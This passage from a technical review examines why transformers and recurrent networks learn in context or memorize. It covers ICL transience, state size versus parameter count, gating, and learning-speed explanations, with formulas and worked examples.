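| Correct label, wrong image | C = 7, D = 3 | a guess | 7 |
| Swapped labels | A = 12, B = 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Neither image nor label | C = 5, D = 3 | a guess | a guess |

A model could pass the last test only through pure in-weights learning (IWL). After a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on that test was just 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing. But on the test with the correct label and the wrong image, the transformer chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time at the end of the main run.

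The swapped labels show that both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. ICL determined most answers at the start of this period, and the hybrid strategy determined most of them by the end.

### Shared and contested parts

ICL and the hybrid use the same second layer. They differ in what the first layer does at the position of each label:

- For ICL, the first layer looks back at the image before the label and attaches information about that image to the label. The second layer then finds the label whose attached image matches the query and copies it.
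- For the hybrid, the first layer attends to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that it turns the label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can match with the query in the same way.

They tested this by swapping weights between training stages. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the transformer, it still changed from ICL to the hybrid at about the same point. When they kept the first layer and the embeddings from one stage, the behaviour stayed as it was at that stage. The change from ICL to the hybrid therefore happens mainly in the first layer.

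The shared second layer also helps ICL emerge. A new transformer trained on ICL-only data made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a transformer that had already learned the hybrid. Second layers from a run that allowed only the hybrid also worked if taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Earlier ones hadn't developed enough to help, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

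### What sharing means for the competition argument

In the 2023 explanation, ICL and IWL are separate mechanisms that need room in the same residual stream. But in the two-layer transformer, they share much of their machinery and conflict over where the first layer attends. A head's attention across positions always adds up to 100%, so a head that attends more to a label attends less to the image before it, however wide the residual stream is.

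Width could still matter indirectly. The hybrid strategy requires storing labels for 12,800 characters in vectors of 64 numbers, and Singh and colleagues found early signs that the attention heads store these labels in overlapping ways. When they sharpened the attention of a single head, that head performed better alone, but the whole network often performed worse. A wider residual stream might reduce this overlap and leave some first-layer heads free for ICL. The 2025 experiments kept the width at 64, so they don't test this.

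The later findings also weaken the 2023 control in two ways. First, if the hybrid helps ICL to develop, results on ICL-only data may not reliably show how width affects ICL when both strategies are available. Second, the IWL-only data left out the correct label as well as the matching image, which makes the hybrid useless. If a similar hybrid replaced ICL in the larger transformers, the control measured the effect of width on pure IWL rather than on the strategy that was competing with ICL.

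### Why competition alone doesn't make ICL fade

Competition between in-context learning (ICL) and memorization explains why one might weaken the other, but not why ICL is the one that weakens. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model can never match two different drawings of a character exactly, because its attention always spreads a little over other positions. Using a memorized label doesn't require this match, so it can eventually give a lower loss.

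The 2025 experiments support this idea. Without widening the models, Singh and colleagues changed the prompts so that the matching image was the same drawing as the query. ICL then persisted in the two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, although the comparison run of that model with different drawings also kept some ICL.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also concludes that in-context learning tends to fade if it ends up performing worse than in-weight learning. In the paper's synthetic task, where every example in the prompt was relevant to the query, in-context learning never faded. It partly faded when the task used Omniglot characters and only half of the examples were relevant.

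Singh and colleagues capture the interaction in a small mathematical model. Training adjusts four vectors, a, b, c and d, towards target values. ICL needs a, b and c, and the hybrid needs d, b and c. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, while a and d represent the two uses of the first layer. The loss is:

loss = (E_ICL + μ) × E_hybrid + α × |a|² × |d|²

- E_ICL and E_hybrid are the errors of the two strategies.
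- μ is the long-run disadvantage of ICL. If it is above zero, learning ICL perfectly still leaves some loss.
- α is the strength of the competition. The last term is large when both a and d are large, so training tends to shrink one of them.

When μ and α are both 0.1, and d is eight times as long as a so that the hybrid takes longer to learn, in-context learning (ICL) appears first and then fades. When μ is zero, ICL, the faster strategy, remains.

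Assuming that greater width lowers α, the formula also suggests that ICL lasts longer in wider models but still disappears. Once the hybrid has almost no error, the first part of the loss barely depends on a, and the competition term shrinks a at a rate of about 2α|d|². Halving α therefore doubles the time that a takes to shrink by a given factor, so ICL lasts twice as long. This agrees with the slower decline in wider transformers, although Singh and colleagues didn't use the model to analyse width.

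The formula also multiplies the error of ICL by E_hybrid. When the hybrid is nearly perfect, there is therefore little training pressure to improve ICL, even if its error is large. In the transformers too, ICL didn't emerge once the hybrid had fully formed, even on data that allowed both. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) also studies this competition in attention-only transformers and shows how it depends on the statistics of the training data.

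### Later experiments on size

*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation similar to the idea that ICL and IWL compete for room. The researchers examined the vectors that transformers produced for the query image. In models good at IWL, the vectors for drawings of the same character formed clear groups, while in models good at ICL, the vectors varied with the label in the prompt. Few models achieved both, which the researchers attribute to encoding the two kinds of information in the same space.

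Their size experiments give a mixed picture. The following accuracies come from moderately skewed data in which 90% of prompts repeated the query character:

| Transformer | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| 8 layers | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| 12 layers | 84.2% | 65.1% |
| 14 layers | 86.5% | 62.9% |
| 16 layers | 73.0% | 62.9% |
| 12 layers, image encoder widened from 64 to 512 | 50.5% | 79.6% |

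The larger image encoder removed ICL almost completely, since guessing gives 50% on the ICL test. The researchers reduced the encoder's output to 64 numbers before passing it to the transformer, so the residual stream was no narrower than before. They suspect that a richer description of each image makes it easier to answer without using the prompt. Enlarging a network can therefore favour IWL if the extra capacity is in the part that recognizes individual items.

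A result from Chen and colleagues seems to contradict the 2023 finding directly. ICL accuracy fell from 84.2% to 51.0% when they raised what appears to be the transformer's embedding width from 64 to 72 or 80. But their runs lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with up to 50 million in the 2023 study, so they can show whether ICL has appeared yet but not how long it will last. Both results could be correct if ICL develops later in the wider transformer.

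Chen and colleagues also built a network that encodes the prompt and the query separately. With random noise added to its outputs during training, it reached about 90% on the ICL test and 82% on the IWL test with this data. Without the noise, IWL accuracy was almost 100% but ICL accuracy was only 55%, so separate encoding alone was not enough to preserve ICL.

For retention over a long run, the closest comparison is from Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They repeated the Omniglot experiment for 40 million steps with four seeds and kept the embedding width at 64. They compared four transformers:

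- an ordinary one with 4 layers
- an ordinary one with 12 layers
- one that started with 4 layers and grew to 12, by copying its middle layers after 50,000 and 100,000 steps
- one that applied the same 4 layers three times

The grown transformer kept more ICL than the ordinary 12-layer one and about as much as the 4-layer one, so greater depth reduced ICL here only when all 12 layers were present from the start. The grown and ordinary 12-layer transformers ended up with the same architecture and the same amount of room in the residual stream, so the difference must come from their training histories. Kapl and colleagues suggest that copying layers that already use the prompt makes ICL harder to displace.

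The transformer that reused its layers kept a similar amount of ICL but was much worse at IWL. It had only a third as many separate layers to store labels in.

### A slower decline isn't persistence

In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in-context learning (ICL) lasted longer in wider transformers over the period they observed, but the results don't show that any width would preserve it indefinitely. If ICL accuracy falls half as fast, it reaches the same low level after twice as many steps. A run that stops earlier can make the ability look permanent, as the 500,000-step runs by Chan and colleagues did.

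Singh and colleagues' results also don't provide a rule for predicting how much longer ICL lasts at a given width. They tested a limited range of widths, with two seeds per experiment, and they restrict their claim to that range.

The transformers were also very small. Chen and colleagues report that a 12-layer model with the same embedding width has about 0.9 million parameters, including its image encoder. A language model with a billion parameters is more than a thousand times larger. Singh and colleagues trained no model of that size, and they name the lack of experiments on large language models as perhaps the most significant limitation of their work. Large language models also have much wider residual streams, their training data contain far more items with a strong skew, and developers commonly train them with weight decay. In the small transformers, each of these differences could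 delay the loss of ICL, so if a large language model still learns from its prompt after long training, that wouldn't show that width was the reason.

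## The view that working memory matters more than parameter count

Kirsch and colleagues argue that the size of a network's state, its working memory, limits in-context learning more than its parameter count does. On this view, a network with many parameters and a small state can store many tasks but hold few new examples, so it should tend to memorize.

### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

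Kirsch and colleagues made their scrambled-digit tasks from MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits. Each task used one random matrix to scramble every picture and gave each of the ten digits a fixed label. The labels could differ between tasks, so a scrambled 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two pictures of the same digit still tend to resemble each other after scrambling.

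A training sequence contained 100 pictures from one task. The transformer predicted the label of each picture from the pictures and labels before it, so it had no examples for its first prediction and 99 for its last.

For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier with two hidden layers, which received one scrambled picture at a time and no examples. It had to identify the picture's task and recall that task's labels. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size, as expected if each parameter stores a fixed number of bits. It never did well on new tasks.

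The transformer could fit more tasks than the classifier. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks, a large enough transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to a switch from memorizing tasks to learning each one from the prompt.

### Memorizing, identifying and learning

Comparing accuracy on the first and last pictures of a sequence, the researchers found three phases as the number of training tasks rose:

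| Phase | Improves with examples on training tasks | Improves with examples on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | No | No |
| Identifying | Yes | No |
| Learning | Yes | Yes |

The first phase is in-weights learning (IWL), the second corresponds to the memorizing solution and the third to the generalizing solution.

The change from identifying to learning was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers of width 64 on different numbers of tasks, with 32 random seeds for each number. Almost every run ended in either a memorizing cluster or a generalizing one. At about 6,000 tasks, some runs began to reach the generalizing cluster, and with more tasks all of them did.

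Near this boundary, the runs that generalized also had lower training loss than the runs that memorized. Memorizing gives a lower training loss only if the network can store the solution. As the number of tasks grew, a transformer of width 64 became less able to memorize them, and it eventually did better by learning from the prompt.

### The state-size experiment

Recurrent networks did much worse than transformers on these tasks. The researchers compared a transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries two vectors from step to step. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer labelled 73.7% of pictures correctly and the LSTM 25.4%, compared with 10% for guessing.

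Kirsch and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's state was too small to hold what it had learned. They therefore trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network with different state sizes. The recurrent networks included:

- ordinary LSTMs
- LSTMs that store a matrix instead of a vector
- grids of up to 24 × 24 small LSTMs.

Networks with similar state sizes performed similarly, whatever their architecture, although their parameter counts differed widely. Performance followed parameter count less closely.

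Giving an LSTM a matrix memory can increase its working memory much more than its parameter count. According to the code in the paper's appendix, a version with one head of size 64 and 64 inputs has about 66,000 parameters, twice as many as an ordinary LSTM with 64 units. Its matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, 32 times the 128 numbers that the ordinary LSTM carries.

State size is proportional to the hidden size (the length of the carried vector) in a recurrent network, and to key size × number of layers × sequence length in a transformer.

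### Example: an LSTM and a transformer

In an LSTM with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs at each step, each unit has four sets of weights, which connect it to all the inputs and to all the units of the previous step.

- Parameters: 4 × (2,048 × 1,024 + 1,024) = 8,392,704, or about 8.4 million
- State: 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 numbers

The default transformer in these experiments has four blocks and an embedding width of 256. At each position, every block stores a key, which later positions use to find a match, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. The key and the value each have 256 numbers across all eight heads.

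- Parameters: 4 × 12 × 256² = 3,145,728, or about 3 million, without the embeddings
- State after 100 positions: 4 × (256 + 256) × 100 = 204,800 numbers

The transformer stores 2,048 numbers for each position, as many as the LSTM stores for the whole sequence. After 100 positions, the transformer's state is 100 times as large as the LSTM's, though it has less than half as many parameters. An LSTM would need 102,400 units and about 42 billion parameters to match that state size.

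This difference could affect whether a network memorizes or generalizes. A network that identifies one of 8,192 stored tasks needs only 13 bits to record the answer, although it also has to process the evidence before reaching that answer. To learn a new task, it has to retain something about up to 99 labelled pictures. A small state might therefore be enough to identify a stored task but not to learn a new one.

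### Ease of training

These networks differed in more than state size, because recurrent networks are harder to train. The LSTM that scored 25.4% had 256 units, and Kirsch and colleagues report that larger ones were harder to optimize. The LSTM's low score may therefore reflect a small state, difficult training or both.

Even the transformers could stall during training. In one run with 2¹⁶ (65,536) tasks, the training loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the transformer learned small regularities in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose. Larger batches shortened the plateau, while more tasks lengthened it. After 50,000 steps, a transformer might be memorizing, generalizing or still on the plateau, depending on the batch size and the number of tasks.

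Batch size may also have affected the comparison of architectures. The appendix lists 512 tasks per batch for the transformer in the state-size experiment and 128 for the grid of LSTMs. If larger batches also help recurrent networks, the transformer had an advantage unrelated to its state.

Using the same order of labels in part of every batch removed the plateau. The transformer memorized that order first and then learned to generalize, even when most of the batch used it. However, transformers that had memorized because there were too few tasks did not later switch to generalizing, even with strong weight decay.

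Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, directly examined how easy networks are to train. In associative recall, the prompt lists key-value pairs such as A 6, C 7 and D 2, and the network has to return the value for a given key. The researchers ran more than 3,000 experiments with transformers and newer recurrent networks, including Mamba, a state-space model. State-space models are recurrent networks that update their state by a linear rule, which in Mamba also depends on the current input.

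Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent networks need a hidden size roughly equal to the sequence length. But Mamba succeeded only within a very narrow range of learning rates, while transformers succeeded over a wide one. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved the task with sequences much longer than its hidden size. Poor tuning therefore caused part of the apparent memory limit, though some recurrent networks still did worse than transformers at small widths.

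Okpekpe and Orvieto also found evidence that state matters. Making recurrent networks wider, which enlarges their state, improved recall more than making them deeper, and recall depended more on how they added parameters than on how many they added.

A large state isn't enough. One-layer transformers kept a key and a value for every position in the prompt, but they failed at every width tested. They succeeded when given either a second layer or a simple convolution, which mixes information from neighbouring positions. The one-layer transformers probably had the information they needed but could not link each value to the key before it.

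### A minimum state for copying

Copying gives the clearest proof that a small state can prevent a network from using its prompt. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered every network whose state has a fixed size, whatever its parameter count. If the state can take |S| different values, and the prompt is a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, then:

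probability of a copying error > 1 − |S| / Dᴸ

The network can produce at most one output string for each value of its state, so it cannot copy more strings than its state has values. To copy 300 random letters, the state needs about 300 × log₂ 26, or 1,410 bits, which is only about 45 numbers at 32 bits each.

In practice, networks with far more memory than this struggled. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-state network. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, did not learn to copy strings of that length.

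The researchers then tested language models trained on the same collection of text. They gave each model a phone book in its prompt and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, so parameter count was a poor guide to performance on this task. In a related test, even the smallest transformer was much better at copying passages of ordinary text than the largest Mamba, although Mamba's state had enough bits to hold the text.

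Fixed-state networks did well when the start of the prompt determined what they had to keep. If the key came before the string, the network could scan for it and discard everything else. Networks trained this way on strings of up to 30 symbols also worked perfectly on longer ones. When the key came after the string, they did poorly on strings longer than those they were trained on. So the state a network needs depends on how much of the prompt it has to retain, as well as on the prompt's length.

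### How much state recall and counting need

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the state that Mamba needs for associative recall. They analysed a simplified one-layer model with embedding width D and N state values per channel, so that its total state is proportional to N × D. To recall facts from the prompt with high probability, it needs:

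N × D proportional to (number of facts) × log(vocabulary size)

Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the state required. Vocabulary size has a much smaller effect, since going from 1,024 symbols to about a million also only doubles the required state. Koren and colleagues proved that the required state cannot grow more slowly than this for any model of this kind. Accuracy in trained models followed their predictions closely, although for the full Mamba they had to adjust a constant to fit the results.

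The requirement can grow much faster when the network has to keep statistics. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba on random Markov chains, with a new chain for every sequence. In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. The best predictor counts how often each symbol has followed each combination of k symbols, then turns the counts into probabilities with a rule like the add-one rule.

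With two symbols, there are 2ᵏ combinations at order k, or 8 at order 3 and 1,024 at order 10. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that for any recurrent network to match this predictor closely, the size of its state in bits must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵏ. Adding layers doesn't remove this requirement. For transformers, the best known construction needs three layers and a hidden size that grows only linearly with k.

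Yet a one-layer Mamba learned the best predictor almost exactly at the orders tested, so a recurrent network with a large enough state can use its prompt very well. Mamba also needed its short convolution, which combines each symbol with the few before it, and it could not learn chains of order k when the convolution covered fewer than k + 1 symbols.

Adding the convolution to a small language model raised its parameter count only from 14.53 to 14.54 million but lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.68 to 27.55. Neither state size nor parameter count would predict such a large effect. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Mamba relies on short convolutions for associative recall.

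### The same state with different results

Other comparisons hold the state size constant or nearly so. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tested a transformer and three recurrent networks, each with three layers of 256 units, on a task that required learning from examples. With 17 or more examples, the Elman network, the simplest of the three, had a significantly higher error than the others. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM did about as well as the transformer.

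The GRU and the Elman network carry the same number of values, 768 across three layers, but the GRU also has gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. How a network updates its state therefore mattered more here than the state's size. The task may also have needed too little memory for the transformer to benefit from its larger state.

How a network retrieves information matters too. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), networks had to compare each item with the one N steps earlier. An LSTM with a 512-dimensional state performed almost perfectly for every N tested. For a selective state-space model with the same state size, the score for distinguishing matches from non-matches fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as N increased.

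### When gating leads to memorization

In most of these copying, recall and Markov-chain experiments, the correct answers change with every prompt, so the network has nothing useful to memorize. The experiments show whether a network can use its prompt, but not whether it would do so if it could memorize the answers instead.

In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) gave state-space models tasks that allow both memorization and in-context learning. The simplest task has P fixed items, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. The prompt shows some items with their labels, but each label is reversed with probability ε. The correct answer is the label in the prompt. If ε is 0.1, a network that memorizes the usual labels is right 90% of the time, and one that reads the prompt can always be right.

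The researchers analysed a simplified state-space model whose gate keeps a fixed fraction of the state at each step. Let α be the fraction of the relevant example that remains when the query arrives. At the start of training, the two strategies grow at these relative rates:

growth of retrieval / growth of memorization = P × α² / [(1 − 2ε) × (1 + α)²]

Retrieval therefore takes the lead if α is above roughly √((1 − 2ε) / P). More items favour retrieval, and faster forgetting favours memorization.

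For example, with 100 items and ε = 0.1, the boundary is at about 0.09. Suppose the gate keeps 80% of the state at each step:

- An example five steps back has an α of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so retrieval grows faster.
- An example 20 steps back has an α of about 0.012, so memorization grows faster.

The model eventually shifts from memorization to retrieval. Tong and colleagues calculated that, when α is small, the time until retrieval takes over is roughly proportional to 1 / (α × ln(1/α)). Moving the example from 20 to 40 steps back makes this time about 43 times as long. The calculation doesn't include the size of the state.

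The same pattern appeared in larger models. In one experiment, the prompt contained up to 512 keys and values of eight tokens each, and each token of a value had a 0.1 probability of differing from its usual form. A model that only memorized the usual values would get the whole value right 43% of the time. Models that started with weak gating learned to use the values in the prompt, while those with the strongest gating stayed at the 43% level throughout training.

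The researchers also tested Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters on choosing a software tool from a list in the prompt. They weakened or strengthened the gating after pretraining, without changing the size of the state, and then trained the models further on tool use. Models with weaker gating chose correctly somewhat more often and were less likely to call a tool that was not on the list.

A drawback of weak gating is that irrelevant items build up in the state. In the synthetic tests, models with strong gating did better on prompts longer than those in training, but only when the relevant item was near the end. The tool-use experiment did not show this benefit over the range tested.

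These experiments are the best evidence that a large enough state does not ensure in-context learning (ICL). A network may have room in its state for the relevant example and still memorize the answer first, because the signal from the prompt is too weak early in training.

### Networks built only from feed-forward layers

State is harder to define in networks that read the whole prompt at once. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained plain feed-forward networks, without attention or recurrence. They compared these with transformers and MLP-Mixers, which apply feed-forward layers alternately across positions and features.

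On regression with eight-dimensional inputs, all three types came close to ridge regression when given enough computation. Plain networks failed when the prompt had more than 26 examples, but Mixers handled much longer prompts. Plain networks did not have this problem in classification.

When Tong and Pehlevan also increased the number of training tasks, all three types moved from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one. The transformer did so with somewhat fewer tasks, so attention may make the change easier, but it isn't necessary. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) similarly reports that all thirteen architectures it tested could learn in context, though some needed more examples than others.

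Comparing plain networks cannot show whether working memory or parameter count matters more, because the two grow together. A longer prompt adds inputs, and each input needs its own weights in the first layer.

### Hybrid language models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, whose state has a fixed size, with attention layers, whose state grows with the prompt. Several recent language models use this design. Qwen3.5, for instance, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

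In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, to compare mixtures of recurrent and attention layers. The smaller models recalled too little from their prompts for a useful comparison. Among the larger ones, models with only recurrent layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding information in long prompts, while a transformer scored about 0.42. Most hybrids came close to or exceeded the transformer's score when a quarter of their layers used attention.

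Scores on ordinary language benchmarks hardly changed with the mixture. A larger state at a similar parameter count therefore improved recall from the prompt without improving the model in general. This is close to what Kirsch and colleagues would predict. Hybrids based on RetNet, whose state decays at a fixed rate, were the one clear exception and had almost no recall even with attention layers.

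In much smaller models, recall stopped improving while the state continued to grow. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) compares four-layer models on sequences of 32 items. A model with one attention layer recalled 7 items and a model with two recalled 10, but further attention layers did not help. All the architectures used far less than 0.1% of their theoretical memory capacity.

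Performance can also depend on how the state is arranged, so different architectures may perform differently even with states of the same size. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that, for one recall task, a model with only state-space layers needs a large state, while a suitable hybrid needs little working memory. The hybrid's recurrent layer extracts the information that determines what its attention layer looks up.

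Modern recurrent layers have much larger states than the LSTMs of 2022. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares recurrent models with 262,144 state values in each layer, 128 times as many as the whole LSTM had in the earlier example. A standard attention layer of the same width, 2,048, would store that many values after 64 tokens. The recurrent models also have matched parameter counts, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2022 state-size experiment.

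### State and parameters within a transformer

The evidence is weaker for transformers alone, because researchers have rarely changed the size of the state without changing something else. A longer prompt enlarges the state but also adds examples. Kirsch and colleagues found that accuracy on the last picture rose when they trained and tested on longer sequences, but either the larger state or the extra examples could explain the improvement.

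The researchers' own results also show that parameter count matters, because only sufficiently large transformers generalized to new tasks. The appendix lists embedding width and key size as separate settings. If they enlarged only the width, the number of stored keys and values stayed the same, so the extra parameters must have made the difference.

A better description of the input can raise accuracy without a larger state. Kirsch and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When they first passed the pictures through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was about 45% after 100 examples, compared with 19% for the transformer that worked from scrambled pixels.

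When Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers, they added parameters without enlarging the state, and the transformers memorized more, which fits the state view well. The view fits the effect of depth less well. Going from 12 to 18 layers makes a transformer's state 50% larger, but Singh and colleagues found that extra layers did not consistently help it keep ICL. Those transformers had developed ICL before losing it, so they evidently had enough state to use the prompt, and something else must have caused the loss.

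## The view that data and learning speed decide the outcome

A network with room for both in-context learning (ICL) and memorization still has to learn each of them, and one may take much longer than the other. On this view, the training data and the speed of learning decide which comes first and how long it lasts. Size matters only as a constraint, because a network that is too small can't store its tasks however long it trains. Once a network is large enough, extra parameters have no fixed effect on the balance.

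### A race between attention and the feed-forward layers

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested whether a transformer generalizes because it runs out of capacity to memorize. They created M items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every prompt showed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label, so the transformer could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. The transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network (MLP) with a hidden width of 512.

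With far fewer than 10,000 items, the transformer memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it always learned to copy and did not memorize. Near 10,000, the result depended on the random starting weights, and few runs ended between these two outcomes.

To explain this, the researchers built a simplified model in which the two strategies don't share any weights. The MLP sees only the query and gives a score for the label it remembers. The attention layer compares the query with the L labelled items in the prompt. The model adds the two results:

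score = MLP(query) + w × Σⱼ aⱼ yⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(β × xⱼ·query)

The model predicts the label +1 when the score is positive. xⱼ is an item in the prompt, yⱼ is its label and aⱼ is the share of attention it receives. The number β sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and w sets how much the copied label counts. ICL requires both β and w to be large.

The two parts still compete, because they learn from the same errors. Let c be the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. Early in training, the attention layer learns at these rates:

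dw/dt = (c / L) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c / L) × w × e^β

The quantity c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the MLP. As w grows, β grows faster, and a larger β makes w grow faster. ICL therefore appears suddenly after a long period with little progress. If the MLP learns all the labels first, c falls to zero and the attention layer stops learning. The attention layer has almost no effect on the MLP at this stage, since it reduces the loss very little until ICL appears.

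### How memorization time sets the threshold

Nguyen and Reddy measure memorization time as twice the sum of c over the whole of training. If the MLP learned nothing, c would stay at one half and this sum would simply equal the elapsed time. If the MLP does learn all the labels, the sum levels off at a final value. ICL appears if the time it needs is shorter than that value:

L × √(2π) × e^(−β₀) < memorization time

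β₀ is the starting value of β. The condition can hold for two reasons:

- The MLP doesn't have the capacity to store all the labels. Its errors never disappear, the sum grows without limit, and ICL always appears in the end.
- The MLP has the capacity, but it needs more time than the attention layer.

The researchers trained the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items to find out which reason applied. The sum levelled off across this range, so a lack of storage can't explain a threshold at 10,000. Memorization time grew roughly as M^0.7, or by about 62% each time the number of items doubled.

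The attention layer takes twice as long to learn when the prompt has twice as many items, so the MLP must have more labels to store if ICL is still to come first. Given the exponent of 0.7, the threshold number of labels should grow as L^(1/0.7), or about L^1.43, where L is the number of items in the prompt. Increasing the prompt from 100 to 200 items would raise the threshold from 10,000 to about 27,000.

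The measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41. The agreement is good evidence for the race, because the 0.7 had come from a separate experiment without an attention layer.

Other features of the data can also affect the race. In an ordinary prompt, the query's label is slightly more likely to be whichever label is more common among the items, and this weak clue pushes w in the right direction at the start. Without this clue, when every prompt contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to learn ICL. Strongly skewed data also help ICL, because the MLP always has rare items left to memorize. This has the same effect as a storage limit, even in a network with plenty of storage.

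### When the race ends in transience

Once ICL has appeared, the transformer makes few errors and the MLP memorizes much more slowly, but it doesn't stop. In the simplified model, this isn't enough to make ICL fade. The value of w keeps growing unless training also penalizes large weights. With a penalty of strength λ on w alone, w settles where

w × e^w = r / λ

The quantity r measures how much the MLP still has to memorize, starting near 1 and falling towards zero. Suppose λ is 0.001:

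- When r is 1, w is about 5.2, and the attention layer on its own gives the correct label a probability of 99.5%.
- When r has fallen to 0.001, w is about 0.57 and the probability is 64%.

ICL fades because the penalty on w stays the same while the benefit of a large w shrinks. The full transformer also lost ICL when Nguyen and Reddy penalized its attention layer more heavily than its MLP.

A penalty on the weights can't fully explain transience, since ICL faded without one in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments. However, Nguyen and Reddy's query is an exact copy of an item in the prompt, and ICL also persisted when Singh and colleagues later used exact copies. The two sets of results are compatible if ICL fades only when something makes it worse than memorization in the long run. Either an imperfect match between query and prompt or a penalty that falls mainly on the attention layer can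 do this.

Nguyen and Reddy limit their conclusion to their own network and say that capacity may matter elsewhere. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues report one threshold set by learning speed and another set by capacity.

### How many documents each solution needs

A network needs enough data, as well as enough time, to learn either solution. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculated how much data in *In-context learning before specialisation*, using the urn problem under another name. Their training set has N documents, each with one of D topics. Each document contains T tokens, drawn independently using its topic's fixed probabilities for the K tokens in the vocabulary. The memorizing solution stores the D topics, and the generalizing solution is the add-one rule.

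The log-odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues describes the same contest with three numbers fitted to the transformer's behaviour. Cagnetta and Christensen fit nothing. They start from a general result in statistics, that estimating parameters from data adds a loss of about half a nat per parameter, divided by the number of observations. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

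Each topic has K − 1 free probabilities, since they must add up to one. A learner that makes the best possible use of the training documents therefore has an extra loss of

D × (K − 1) / (2NT)

compared with a predictor that already knows the topics. No network can do better than this on average. The memorizing solution becomes available roughly when the number of training tokens, NT, exceeds the number of probabilities to be learned, which is about DK. This gives the first sample size:

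N_spec = DK / T

The add-one rule needs less information. Apart from the final rescaling to probabilities, it is linear in the token counts, and a learner that knows only this has about K² parameters to estimate, however many topics there are. Its extra loss is about K² / (2NT). Learning the rule is worthwhile once this extra loss is smaller than G, the average gain from using the rule instead of treating all tokens as equally likely:

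N_icl = K² / (2TG)

The number of topics appears only in N_spec. More topics therefore postpone memorization without delaying ICL.

### Example: 512 topics

Take a vocabulary of 32 tokens, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens.

- N_spec = 512 × 32 / 128 = 128 documents
- N_icl = 32² / (2 × 128 × G) = 4 / G documents

G can be at most about 0.41 nats, the difference between guessing uniformly and knowing the document's topic exactly. ICL therefore needs at least about 10 documents. The average gain is smaller because the add-one rule has little data at the start of each document. The exact formula for the rule's loss gives a G of about 0.23, which raises N_icl to about 17 documents.

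The generalizing solution is then the only one the network can learn between roughly 17 and 128 documents. With ten times as many topics, this range would still start at 17 documents but extend to 1,280. With fewer than about 70 topics, the range would disappear, because the network could learn the topics as early as it could learn the add-one rule.

Memorization begins at 128 documents, but most of it happens later. In 128 documents, at most a quarter of the 512 topics can appear, and a network can't learn a topic it hasn't seen. At that point the formula gives an extra loss of 0.48 nats, which is more than the possible gain of 0.41 nats. With 1,280 documents the extra loss is about 0.05 nats, so a network can get most of the benefit of knowing the topics.

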